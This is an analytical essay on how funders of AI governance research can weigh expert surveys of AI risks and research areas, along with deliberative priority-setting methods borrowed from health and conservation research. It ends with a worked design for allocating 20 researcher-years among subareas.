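The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the death threshold. The organisers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some kinds of damage already exceed that sum every year. One expert still doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. An expert on biological weapons would more naturally think about deaths. So the 13% for false information and the 21% for weapons may refer to quite different events.

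Some answers may include harm that would have happened without AI. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from a biased medical formula or only the harm beyond what doctors would otherwise have caused. In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, an announcement of the study, Vasco Grilo similarly wondered whether the experts would have given much the same figures for catastrophes from any source. If so, AI might have become associated with existing dangers without adding much to them.

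The percentages also can't be added up, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how often the risks occur together. Eighteen risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely if they were independent, but only 10% likely if all eighteen always happened together. The categories overlap too. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

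The participants were specialists in AI risk, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 completed the survey, and others nominated themselves, so the most worried people may have been the most willing to answer. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a disaster that kills 800 million people by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%, but the survey's estimates differ too much in meaning for a comparison to show which group is right.

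A funder can reasonably conclude that many informed people take a wide range of AI risks seriously. Entering 21.5% in a budget calculation as a measured frequency would be a mistake, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief.

### How the list of categories changes the answers

When people divide probability among several categories, they tend to start from an even split and adjust too little towards what they believe, so their answers depend on how the categories are drawn. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who studied this bias in 2005, called it *partition dependence*.

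Suppose a funder believes that labour and the economy should get 20% of a budget, risk management 50% and crisis stability 30%. When a survey form lists these three areas, the funder starts with an even split of a third each and moves only halfway towards those beliefs, so labour gets about 27%. If the form instead splits labour into wages, unemployment, retraining and inequality, it lists six areas and the even split is about 17% each. The same halfway adjustment then gives each part of labour about 11%. Labour's total rises from about 27% to 43%, although the funder's opinion of it has not changed.

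The same bias may have affected the Delphi study's main result. The experts divided their points among five levels of harm, so an even split would put 20% on catastrophe. If experts started from that split and moved only three quarters of the way to their actual beliefs, one who thought a catastrophe impossible would report 5%, and one who thought the chance was about 7% would report 10%. A modest bias could therefore produce figures near both of the study's headline thresholds.

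The averages alone are not enough to tell whether the number of levels on the severity scale raised the reported chances of catastrophe. One reason to suspect it did is that experts also gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe to harm to AI systems themselves, one of the 24 risks, although the scale did not cover such harm and several experts said that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. Organisers could test for the bias by giving half the experts a scale with ten levels, only one of them catastrophic. If that half reported a substantially lower chance of catastrophe, the number of levels would explain part of the original figure.

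Splitting a category has the opposite effect when people choose a few favourites. In the question about top concerns, 22% of the experts chose disinformation and 22% chose the closely related loss of a shared reality. If the organisers had merged the two, between 22% and 44% would have chosen the combined category, depending on how many chose both. It could easily have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks. So a group can help its subarea win a vote by keeping it whole, or get it a larger share of a budget by splitting it up.

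### From risks to research areas

Even a perfect ranking of risks would not tell a funder which research to support. Saeri and colleagues say that their ranking reflects perceived danger rather than the costs and benefits of acting. They did not ask how well different measures would work or how many people already work on each risk.

These omissions can reverse the order of priorities. Suppose one project could cut the chance of catastrophe from false information by a twentieth, while another could cut the chance from dangerous capabilities by only a fiftieth. On the study's figures, the first project would lower the chance by 0.64 percentage points and the second by 0.43, so the project on the fifth risk in the table would deserve funding before the project on the top risk.

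The fall between the two scenarios may reflect how tractable each risk is. Pragmatic mitigations removed about 58% of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, 44% from dangerous capabilities and 39% from power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues suggest three explanations for the larger falls in percentage points: the risks may be easier to reduce, measures may already be under way, or high figures may have more room to fall. Comparing proportions largely addresses the third explanation, but not the first two.

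What governments and companies could do also differs from what one more researcher could do. An expert who thought an international agreement would slow the AI race might still think that researchers could do little to bring one about. The organisers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, so each expert imagined a different set of policies.

Risks and research areas don't match one to one. Verification could help reduce competitive dynamics, weapons and dangerous capabilities, but it isn't among the 24 listed because it isn't itself a risk. Addressing power centralisation may require work on antitrust, labour and forms of government. A funder would have to estimate how much each subarea reduces each risk, add up the effects, and avoid counting the same catastrophe twice where risks overlap.

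The experts' written reasons can help with that. Several thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that develop AI are best placed to profit from it. If they are right, technical safeguards inside a model would do little to reduce this risk, and competition policy or labour protections might do more. A funder learns more about what to support from that argument than from the 18%.

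The study can also help researchers decide whom their work should serve. The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. On this view, a project on false information might do more good by advising regulators than by teaching users to spot fakes.

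MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, concludes that risks of this size call for stronger controls, enforceable rules and, in some cases, international coordination. These recommendations are too general to show whether to hire an antitrust lawyer or an expert on verification.

### A ranking of technical research

O'Brien and colleagues came closer to what a funder needs, because they asked about research and not about risks. In their survey of 105 technical areas, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each area they knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

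- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged each set of ratings and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

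| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
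| Testing for cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The survey's main finding could have changed if one rater had scored one area slightly lower. All three raters gave the first-place area a 5 for importance. If one of them had given it a 4, its average importance rating would have been 4.67 and its score 19.83, which would have put it third. A 3 would have lowered the score to 18.42 and put it sixth.

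Scores are steadier when more people rate an area. Sixteen people rated detecting hidden abilities in AI models, which came sixth with a score of 18.59. If one of them had rated its importance one point lower, the score would have fallen by only about 0.27, compared with 1.42 for the first-place area. A funder might reasonably trust the sixth-place ranking more than the first-place one.

O'Brien and colleagues published a list of the fifteen most promising areas and said that each scored at least 4 on both scales, but two scored lower on tractability, at 3.86 and 3.50. The area that scored 3.50, on how language models reason and where their reasoning fails, also appears on a separate list of important areas that are hard to make progress on. Readers who need a firm cut-off can apply it themselves.

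### Multiplying opinions

Multiplying the averages treats the answers as quantities, but they only have an order. "Strongly agree" is above "agree", but nobody has established that it is 25% more, as scoring them 5 and 4 implies. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5 changes some of the rankings. For example, the area about how models reason ranks just above evaluation methods on the original numbering, by 17.5 to 17.4, but just below it on the new one, by 10.0 to 10.1.

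Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness makes sense because each factor in that framework is a ratio with units that cancel. The survey's ratings have no such units. Someone who strongly agrees that solving an area's problems would "significantly reduce" a risk is expressing confidence that the effect would be significant, and could give a 5 whether they expected a reduction of a tenth or of nine tenths.

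This problem may affect the order of the top areas less than the size of the gaps between scores. If the scores are added instead of multiplied, the first six areas stay in the same order except for a tie for second place. But an area with a score of 20 does not necessarily deserve twice as much money as one with a score of 10, because the true ratio could be close to one or above a hundred.

The tractability statement has one advantage over a general question about how solvable a problem is. It is about *additional* money, so respondents can take an area's existing funding into account. But a funder who then divides the score by existing funding may count neglectedness twice.

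### Experts who rate their own fields

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had written papers that exemplify the areas on their list. These people were well informed, but most had chosen to spend their careers on the areas they rated. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area that was both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a strong signal for funders, but one would expect the same result if researchers leave fields they consider hopeless.

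Raters' tendency to praise their own field distorts the ranking if some groups do it more than others, but not if all do it equally. Suppose an area deserves 4 on both scales, for a score of 16. If its raters add half a point to each rating, it scores 20.25 and moves from outside the top fifteen to second place. The survey results cannot show whether such an area ranks high because it is better or because its raters were more generous.

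Organisers could reduce this problem by asking everyone to rate the same five or six well-known areas as well as their own, then adjusting for those who tend to give high marks. The Delphi study allows a different rough check, because only experts on a risk rated its severity but everyone could name it as a top concern. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth for severity. Outsiders may have overrated a familiar problem or cared about harms that the severity scale missed.

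Broad patterns are more reliable than individual places in the ranking. Most of the top fifteen areas involve testing, detecting or monitoring, while mathematical theory came near the bottom. But the survey divided testing into several areas, including weapons, cyberattacks and deception. If these had been a single area, testing would have filled fewer of the top places, even if respondents' opinions of it had been the same.

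The survey deliberately left out policy and governance, and only 7% of respondents who named a main field chose public policy. The high score for monitoring AI agents is some evidence that governments could eventually rely on good monitoring tools. The score does not help a funder decide whether to pay a lawyer to write rules for agents, and it is even less relevant to antitrust or crisis stability.

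### Surveys about governance

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) describes a survey that suits the problem better. Rethink Priorities ran it for Open Philanthropy in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. They invited 229 people with knowledge of longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded.

Respondents described their main plan for getting through the development of advanced AI safely, then said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. They could also suggest further goals. Two more questions covered the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and the likely date of transformative AI. Researchers could use these answers to check whether support for a goal depends on expecting advanced AI soon or on favouring a particular plan. For example, if only people who expect advanced AI within five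 years support a goal, a funder who expects it later has less reason to fund that goal.

Asking how people feel about funding is also closer to the decision than asking whether a goal is important. Someone might rate a goal as important but oppose funding it because they expect attempts to reach it to backfire.

People originally had to request access to the survey results. Since July 2023 anyone with the link has been able to read them, but MichaelA and MaxRa still ask readers to follow a policy on sharing them. This limits how much the survey can contribute to public debate about the field's priorities.

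*New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a GovAI survey on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded, including Dafoe and Muehlhauser. They rated 50 practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, hiring outside auditors and protecting models from theft.

A majority of the surveyed experts supported 49 of the 50 practices, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were negative. For a policymaker, this was useful evidence that outside audits were not a fringe idea. But it was little help to anyone choosing which five practices to work on, because the experts could agree with one practice without giving up another.

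Schuett and colleagues also found that AI company staff agreed with the practices more strongly on average than academics did. Company staff may know the technology better, or the most cooperative employees may have been the ones who chose to take part. Either way, a survey with a different mix of respondents would have given different averages.

| Survey | Year of the answers | Respondents | What they rated |
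|---|---|---|---|
| MichaelA and MaxRa | 2022 | 107 | 53 intermediate goals |
| Schuett and colleagues | 2023 | 51 | 50 practices for AI companies |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 53 | 105 areas of technical research |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2025 | 272 | 24 risks |

To compare governance subareas directly, a survey could combine the best features of these four. Respondents could divide an extra $10 million among subareas, which would force them to choose, and mark any where they think more work would do harm. Half could see a list of ten subareas and half a list of thirty, to test whether their answers depend on how the field is divided (partition dependence). Everyone could also rate the same few subareas. Even then, labour economists would know little about verification, so the organisers would have to decide how much weight to give answers from outside a respondent's field.

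### The objection to polling

A critic in an online discussion in 2023 argued that a survey is the wrong tool for finding good intermediate goals. The critic thought researchers should reason carefully back from a final aim, such as surviving the development of AI. They should also attack one another's ideas, identify the main obstacles and gather information on the available options, in order to discover valuable goals and problems that nobody has noticed. The critic accepted that surveys can create *common knowledge*, where people know what others think and know that others know it too, but considered this a separate task.

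Surveying more experts does little to correct a mistake they share. Suppose each expert's estimate contains a personal error of typically 1 point and a shared error of 0.5. If the personal errors are independent, averaging 25 experts reduces that part to 0.2, for a total error of about 0.54. Averaging 250 reduces the total only to about 0.50. If all the experts have misunderstood how a treaty could work, a larger survey will not correct the mistake, though one person with a good argument might.

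The objection is weaker if it means that surveys discover nothing. Schuett and colleagues' respondents suggested 50 practices beyond the 50 they rated, and O'Brien and colleagues also asked their respondents to name missing areas. Ratings cannot produce such suggestions, so organisers who want new ideas should leave plenty of room for comments, though a survey can still only collect ideas that someone has already had.

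Careful reasoning doesn't always settle the question either, since Muehlhauser's long discussions of possible goals ended in disagreement. An argument can look sound to its author but fail at a step that an engineer or diplomat would immediately question. A funder who relies on one such argument may not realise how unusual its assumptions are. A survey can easily reveal this, though unusual assumptions aren't necessarily wrong.

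Common knowledge can also be worth more than the critic concedes. Suppose ten institutes would each support an outside audit scheme if they expected most of the others to join, but each believes the others oppose it. None will act. A published survey could change that by revealing the shared support, even if it contained no new arguments.

Surveys also help in deciding where to reason carefully. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disagreements about values, such as who ought to be responsible for it. More evidence could settle the first kind but probably not the second. O'Brien and colleagues found that raters agreed most about methods of testing and monitoring, and that three of the ten widest disagreements were about hardware and infrastructure security. Another poll on hardware security would probably reproduce the split,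 but a study of why the raters disagree might change some of their minds.

A funder can combine the two methods by asking experts about the steps of an argument instead of its conclusion. For verification, chip engineers could estimate whether an inspector would notice a hidden training run, and former negotiators could estimate whether governments would admit the inspector. Neither group would have to compare the importance of verification with that of antitrust or labour markets, which few of them are qualified to do. If the engineers thought detection likely and the negotiators thought access almost impossible, the funder would know to pay for work on access first.

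## How a field can deliberate over its own growth

*Deliberation* is an exchange of reasons that can change people's opinions, the options they consider, and the criteria they use to choose among them. A survey mostly collects opinions that people already hold, and a vote counts preferences among fixed options. An agenda by a single author may give excellent reasons, but the author can publish it before anyone has responded to them.

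Suppose a panel is comparing verification with labour economics, and a former weapons inspector mentions that companies will not open their data centres unless inspectors can protect trade secrets. If the panel only votes, the inspector's knowledge affects one ballot, but if it deliberates first, it could add the protection of secrets to its list as a new area and might fund it first. The Delphi study in the previous section falls between voting and deliberation, because its experts read one another's comments but kept to a fixed list of 24 risks.

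Health researchers and conservation scientists have much more practice than AI governance researchers at choosing research questions as a group. They have tried methods with a lot of discussion and methods with almost none.

### Patients and clinicians in one room

The James Lind Alliance is a British non-profit initiative that helps patients, carers and clinicians choose questions for medical research. It developed its method because drug companies and universities had often overlooked questions that mattered to the people who give and receive treatment. Each partnership covers one condition or area of care. The guidebook of the James Lind Alliance (2021) sets out the procedure:

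1. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians agrees the scope and runs an open survey on what people want research to find out.
2. The group merges similar answers into questions and removes any that research has already answered.
3. In another survey, people typically choose ten questions from this list. The group uses the results to make a shortlist of about 25.
4. Between 12 and 30 patients, carers and clinicians meet for a day, rank the shortlist and agree on a Top 10.

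Participants rank the shortlist at home before they meet. At the workshop, each explains in turn which questions they consider most and least important. Three small groups then rank all the questions, and the chair combines their rankings. Participants form new groups to revise the combined list, then everyone meets to settle the Top 10, voting if discussion fails. Taking turns and changing groups make it harder for one confident speaker to dominate. Clinicians who also do research can take part, but other researchers and funders may only watch.

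In the shortlisting survey, the Alliance counts patients and clinicians separately, so that 1,000 clinicians have no more influence than 100 patients. In its partnership on dental health, which had 38 questions, each group's most popular question got 38 points and its least popular got 1, and the organisers added the two scores. This method also favours compromise. A question that came first among clinicians and 30th among patients would have scored 38 + 9 = 47, while one that came tenth in both groups would have scored 58.

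If the groups want very different things, a combined ranking can leave out what each wants most. The type 2 diabetes partnership found such different priorities among the groups that it dropped the combined ranking. It kept the 23 questions that were in any group's top ten and added one that ranked high among Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents.

The guidebook advises against asking people to rate every question on a scale, because the scores come out too close together. GovAI's survey of company practices had a similar problem. Making people choose ten questions forces them to leave others out. The Alliance admits that different people on a different day might choose a different Top 10, so the difference between tenth and eleventh place means little.

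### Scoring without discussion

A panel of 15 experts from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed the CHNRI method between 2005 and 2007. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2017) reviews its first 50 applications.

A small team begins by defining the health problem, the population and the period in which research should bring results. It invites researchers to submit ideas and merges them into a list of up to about 200. Other researchers, sometimes joined by policymakers, then score each idea by answering yes-or-no questions under several criteria. The five standard criteria are whether research can answer the question, whether the resulting measure would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it would prevent, and whether it would make health more equal. Each idea gets a score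 from 0 to 100 on each criterion. On average, 48 people scored 86 ideas per exercise.

People outside research can then decide how much each criterion should count. Suppose one idea scores 90, 80, 40, 70 and 60 on the five criteria, and another scores 60, 65, 90, 65 and 55. With equal weights, the first idea is ahead by 68 to 67. If stakeholders count deliverability, the third criterion, twice, the second is ahead by 71 to 63. The weights can reverse a ranking even when nobody disputes the scores. But 37 of the 50 exercises involved no outside stakeholders, so the values behind those rankings came from the organisers and the researchers.

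Scorers work alone because, as Rudan (2016) explains in an earlier paper also titled *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a crowd's judgement is useful only if its members do not influence one another. This protects the result from loud or eminent people, but it also stops useful facts from spreading. If one of 48 scorers knows that an experiment has already failed, only that person's score will be lower.

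To find out how many scorers the method needs, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in a further paper of the same title, drew repeated samples of different sizes from 91 scorers. The scorers' collective opinion settled at a sample of about 45, according to *Editor's view*, an editorial by one of the method's developers. Even so, a stable result can be wrong if the scorers share a mistake.

The method deals with close results and disagreement mainly by reporting them. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a later application with 42 scorers, gives a confidence interval for each score and a measure of agreement. Readers can see which ideas the scorers disagreed about, but the standard procedure has no step for reconsidering those ideas.

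The time horizon chosen at the start can largely determine which areas rank highest. Most of the 50 exercises looked ten years ahead, which Rudan and colleagues think helps to explain why research on delivering existing treatments often ranked above basic research. The horizon matters just as much when choosing between written answers and training in AI governance, so a funder should settle it openly before anyone scores an area.

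### Cutting hundreds of questions to fifty

The conservation scientist William Sutherland developed a method that combines a vote with a workshop and usually produces a long list of, say, 50 or 100 questions. *A Collaboratively-Derived Science-Policy Research Agenda* applies it to the relationship between science and policy. The 52 participants came from government, non-governmental organisations, universities and industry. They consulted at least 83 other people and submitted 239 questions, which the organisers sorted into 12 themes. Each participant was then supposed to pick about 50 and could suggest better wording, but only 29 voted. The final screening took place at a two-day workshop in Cambridge in April 2011.

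Conservationists have used much the same steps. For *The 50 Most Important Questions Relating to the Maintenance and Restoration…*, on connecting habitats in the Alps, 109 people from 26 organisations produced 484 questions, and two rounds of voting reduced them to 50. Before the workshop for an Israeli exercise, *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation*, 19 people marked each question "keep" or "discard".

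Ties matter less in a list of 50, because participants only have to settle those at the cut-off. An unusual concern is also more likely to make a list of 50 than a Top 10. But a funder who can pay for only five projects still has to choose among the 50.

### Whether research followed

A priority-setting exercise is only useful if it changes what people study, and there is little evidence on whether this happens. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) reported that nobody appeared to have formally checked how many of the Alliance's priorities had received funding. They interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships and found that inviting funders to meetings was not enough to influence their decisions. Partnerships did better when they worked closely with funders after publishing their priorities, for instance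 to design a joint call for proposals.

The partnerships have had some direct successes. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, paid for two studies as a result of the partnership on dementia, according to *Research Priorities*. But seven years after the partnership on Lyme disease chose its priorities, no British research had addressed them. Doctors dispute the causes and treatment of the disease's chronic form, and the partnership could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group.

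The most detailed check, *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance…* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), compared 452 British studies, worth nearly £113 million, with the 23 priorities that a partnership had discussed at its final workshop. It found that 365 studies at least partly addressed the top priority, finding effective and kinder treatments. Five priorities had no studies, including making hospital a better experience, which children themselves had put first.

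The funding for treatment research does not show that funders followed the list, because they would probably have supported it anyway. The count also starts in January 2020, and the partnership ran its first survey that year, so some of the grants are older than the list. The five gaps are more informative. When 16 funders met after the exercise, most thought they were largely funding what they should. Each may have assumed that someone else was covering the rest.

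Reviewers can also undermine a funder's priorities. *How can we improve priority-setting for investments in health research?*, a case study of tuberculosis, suggests that academics who review grant proposals may act as gatekeepers, favouring research that fills gaps in knowledge over research with practical uses. The same could happen in AI governance if a funder made crisis stability a priority but let reviewers reject proposals that would not interest an academic journal.

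Emergency medicine for children has a better record of follow-through. A network of researchers in Britain and Ireland has addressed most of the priorities it chose in 2015, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. The network could run the studies itself, which probably helped. But it had not consulted patients or families, and some members may have voted for research they already planned to do, which would have made the priorities easier to achieve.

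There is less evidence that CHNRI has influenced funders. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* describes a 2009 meeting at which the World Health Organization tried to interest funders in the results. Sixteen representatives took part on condition of anonymity, and their views did not commit them to fund anything. Eight years later, Rudan and colleagues still listed an effect on funders as something that had yet to be demonstrated. The simplest remedy is for a funder to commit the money before the deliberation starts.

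### Agendas in AI governance

AI governance has many lists of research questions, some made with little deliberation. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collects suggestions from people at GovAI for junior researchers looking for a project. The topics range from nuclear safety in China to companies that rent out computing power. Each idea reflects only its writer's view, and Anderljung and Carlier make no strong claim that any is a top priority.

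*AI governance and strategy*, by Barnard and Robertson, covers ten topics and focuses on the questions that seem most useful to Barnard. They say that neither had held a job in AI governance research or implementation. Barnard doubts that international agreements on AI will matter much, so most of the questions on that topic are about whether such agreements could work. Barnard and Robertson explain this, so readers can allow for it. A co-author with the opposite view might have added questions about how to draft an agreement.

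More people helped to shape *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024). A sociotechnical approach means studying AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. Most of the discussion took place at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, between researchers and practitioners who usually work separately. The final agenda has 15 proposals, on subjects such as legal liability and support for whistleblowers.

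Curtis and colleagues dropped ideas that involved no new research, had minimal support, or had no contributor available to discuss them in depth. The last rule makes it easier to write a good agenda, but it is a poor way to find neglected areas. If nobody at the workshop knew about crisis stability, for example, the rule would exclude it, even though that lack of expertise would be a reason to give it more attention.

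Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* draws on existing literature and discussions with the organisation's partners. It sets out 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones for policymakers and researchers.

The AI Policy Research Roadmap came out of a November 2024 summit in Stockholm organised by research groups at Umeå University in Sweden and at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Its priority areas include cross-border governance, ways to measure AI's benefits and risks, and the needs of particular sectors, according to Digital Watch's record of a session on the roadmap, *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025, followed a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries and focuses on technical safety research.

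Curtis and colleagues, the roadmap and the Singapore Consensus name promising areas without ranking them. This probably makes agreement easier, since nobody has to sign a document that ranks their work last. But an unranked list is little help to a funder who can afford only three areas. The rankings by O'Brien and colleagues and by Saeri and colleagues came from surveys, so the field's rankings have involved less discussion than some of its lists.

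The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise evidence for governments without prescribing policy. The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel, through which researchers can contribute to regulation. Neither panel exists to divide up research money, but researchers may take up gaps that either panel points out.

### Who should take part

A new participant can notice a gap that others have missed. At the session on the roadmap, Eltjo Poort of the consultancy CGI pointed out that the AI Act pays a lot of attention to companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. Consultants who assemble systems for clients are somewhere in between, and he thought policy had partly overlooked them. An expert on the Act who had never worked for such a firm might not have raised this.

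The role of AI companies is harder to decide. They know how people use their products and which safety measures they could realistically adopt, but they have an interest in which research gets done. Strauss and colleagues found few company papers on risks after deployment, and a panel full of company staff might also give those risks low priority. The James Lind Alliance asks workshop participants to declare their interests and share short biographies in advance. A funder in AI governance could go further by letting company staff give evidence and correct factual errors, but not score areas in which researchers would investigate their employers.

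It is also unclear who in AI governance corresponds to a patient. Some areas have an obvious affected group, such as workers whose employers use AI to monitor them. Nearly everyone has a stake in avoiding nuclear war, but that stake does not give them knowledge of how an automated warning system might fail. The case for including the public is therefore stronger for some decisions than for others.

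*Editor's view* argues that experts, not lay people, should compare large numbers of research ideas. This makes sense for judging whether a study would work, but is less convincing for deciding how much to value privacy compared with growth, where a chip engineer has no special authority. The CHNRI method can separate these questions by having experts estimate what research would achieve while a wider group weights the criteria.

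The separation is imperfect, because deciding what counts as success involves values. Credibility also matters. *Research priorities for managing the impacts and dependencies of business*, which uses Sutherland's method, says that participants must have relevant knowledge and that others must recognise that they have it. Officials may ignore a panel that makes basic technical mistakes, even if it is representative, and the public may distrust an expert panel drawn entirely from industry.

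Researchers outside the United States and Europe often have different priorities. At the roadmap session, Virginia Dignam of Umeå University argued that AI reinforces inequalities that particularly affect poorer countries. Joanna Bryson objected to a single global system of governance because powerful companies would probably capture it, and noted that many people who push for uniformity come from the country where much of the power is concentrated. But all the speakers whose employers appear in the record worked in Europe or North America. A member of Tanzania's parliament was due to attend but could not, and an organiser who invites only one person from Africa risks having none.

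A panel can include members from poorer countries and still give those countries little influence. If five of its 50 members come from poorer countries, averaging all 50 scores gives those countries a tenth of the weight. Counting each region's scores separately, as the James Lind Alliance does with patients and clinicians, would give them more. Somebody would still have to decide which groups to count separately, because the scores cannot determine that.

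### Keeping room for minority bets

Agreement is useful when people have to act together, as with a treaty, but researchers don't all have to work on the same thing. Kitcher's argument about rival methods suggests that a field can do better if some people pursue the less popular method. A procedure that rewards broad support will tend to remove projects that use less popular methods.

Some priority-setting exercises in health research give rejected questions another chance. In *Setting the top 10 priorities for obesity and weight-related research (POWeR)*, workshop participants received a shortlist of 30 questions and ten others that had missed it, and anyone could argue for bringing one of the ten back. *Development of the Dutch translational knowledge agenda for inherited metabolic diseases* describes a stricter "one in, one out" rule, under which participants who wanted to add a question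 to their table's list had to remove another and explain why. This rule keeps the list short and makes people compare the two questions.

Both rules still require a dissenter to persuade the others. That is reasonable for a shared list, but a funder can also set aside some money that dissenters control.

### A design for 20 researcher-years and 12 areas

Suppose a funder has 20 researcher-years to allocate among 12 possible subareas. It sets aside one researcher-year (about 210 working days) for the deliberation and three researcher-years for dissenters, which leaves 16 for the main allocation. It recruits a panel of 16 people. Half are researchers, and half are people who would use the research or be affected by it, such as officials and trade unionists. At least four panel members come from outside the United States and Europe.

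| Step | What happens | Days | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Staff brief the panel on all 12 areas, and each half of the panel picks four | 24 | The diabetes partnership used a similar rule, but nobody has tested whether it finds better areas |
| Written cases | For each remaining area, one person argues for funding it and another argues against | 60 | Judgement |
| Scoring | Members score alone, meet to discuss, then score again | 64 | Other fields have tested separate scoring and workshops, but not this combination |
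| Reserve | Dissenters allocate three researcher-years | – | Judgement, with a theoretical argument behind it |
| Review | The funder checks the results after a year | – | Other fields repeat their exercises, but the interval is a judgement |

The remaining 62 days are for an organiser. No one has shown that this design would work for AI governance. Curtis and colleagues propose, among other things, experiments on which forms of deliberation lead to robust agreement in the field, so the funder could treat its own exercise as a small test.

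**Screening.** The funder keeps any area that either half of the panel picks. If the two halves agree on two areas, six remain. Before the list is final, any member can argue for replacing a chosen area with a rejected one. The funder records why it dropped the others and any events that would make it reconsider them.

**Written cases.** For each area, one person argues in favour and another argues against, and each has five days to write. The person in favour says what the first two researcher-years would produce, who would use it, and how small a team could do it. The person against looks for existing work, missing data and possible harm. Assigning a critic to each area helps bring out its weaknesses even if everyone on the panel likes it, or if the panel's only specialist is an enthusiast.

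**Scoring.** Members estimate how much good each extra pair of researcher-years would do in each area, instead of giving the area a single mark. They make their first estimates privately, to keep them independent, and revise them after the discussion. The table shows the panel's median estimates, in invented units. A fourth pair would add no more than 3 units in any area.

| Area | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
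|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| AI agents | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Risk management in AI companies | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Crisis stability | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Labour and the economy | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Forms of government | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The funder allocates its eight pairs one at a time, starting where the added value is highest. The first seven go to verification (three), AI agents (two), risk management (one) and crisis stability (one). For the last pair, a second one in risk management and a first one in labour would each add 4. The funder should also treat a narrow lead as a tie, because it has only sixteen scorers and CHNRI exercises need about 45 for stable results. It could agree beforehand that ties go to an area with no funding yet, because it would learn more from starting there. Under that rule, labour gets the last pair, and the total value is 48.

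Giving four researcher-years to each of the top four areas would have produced 46 units, so the detailed scoring adds only 2. The researcher-year spent on the deliberation could have added about 2 units elsewhere, so a funder that already knew the best four areas would gain almost nothing overall from the exercise. A funder that would otherwise have picked four of the six at random could have expected 38 units, so it would gain 10 and give up about 2. These sums treat the areas as independent, and the panel should discuss any pair that might be worth much more together.

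The funder can keep the median for the main round and let any three members claim the reserve for an area that received nothing. Forms of government, for example, got nothing in the main round. If thirteen members valued its first pair at 2 and three valued it at 30, the median would be 2, but the mean would be 7.25, which would have been enough for funding. Using means for every area would encourage members to exaggerate, since one member could raise an area's mean by 12 by claiming a value of 200.

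The dissenters have to explain their reasons and predict what the work will achieve. Other members can comment but can block the grant only by showing that it is likely to do harm. If the next best use of a pair is worth 4, backing the dissenters is better when they have more than about a 7% chance of being right. This assumes that the majority's figure of 2 is correct if the dissenters are wrong. The choice of three researcher-years depends on how far the funder trusts the panel, and a funder who trusts it more could set aside less.

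**Review.** After a year, the funder checks whether the researchers it paid for worked on the areas the panel chose, then compares the results with the written cases and the dissenters' prediction. Bish and colleagues suggest repeating their comparison every five years, which is probably too slow for AI governance. The funder should not move every researcher whose first year was disappointing, because people need time to learn a subject. It can redirect vacant posts immediately and let other projects finish, unless a trigger event or evidence of harm justifies stopping them sooner.
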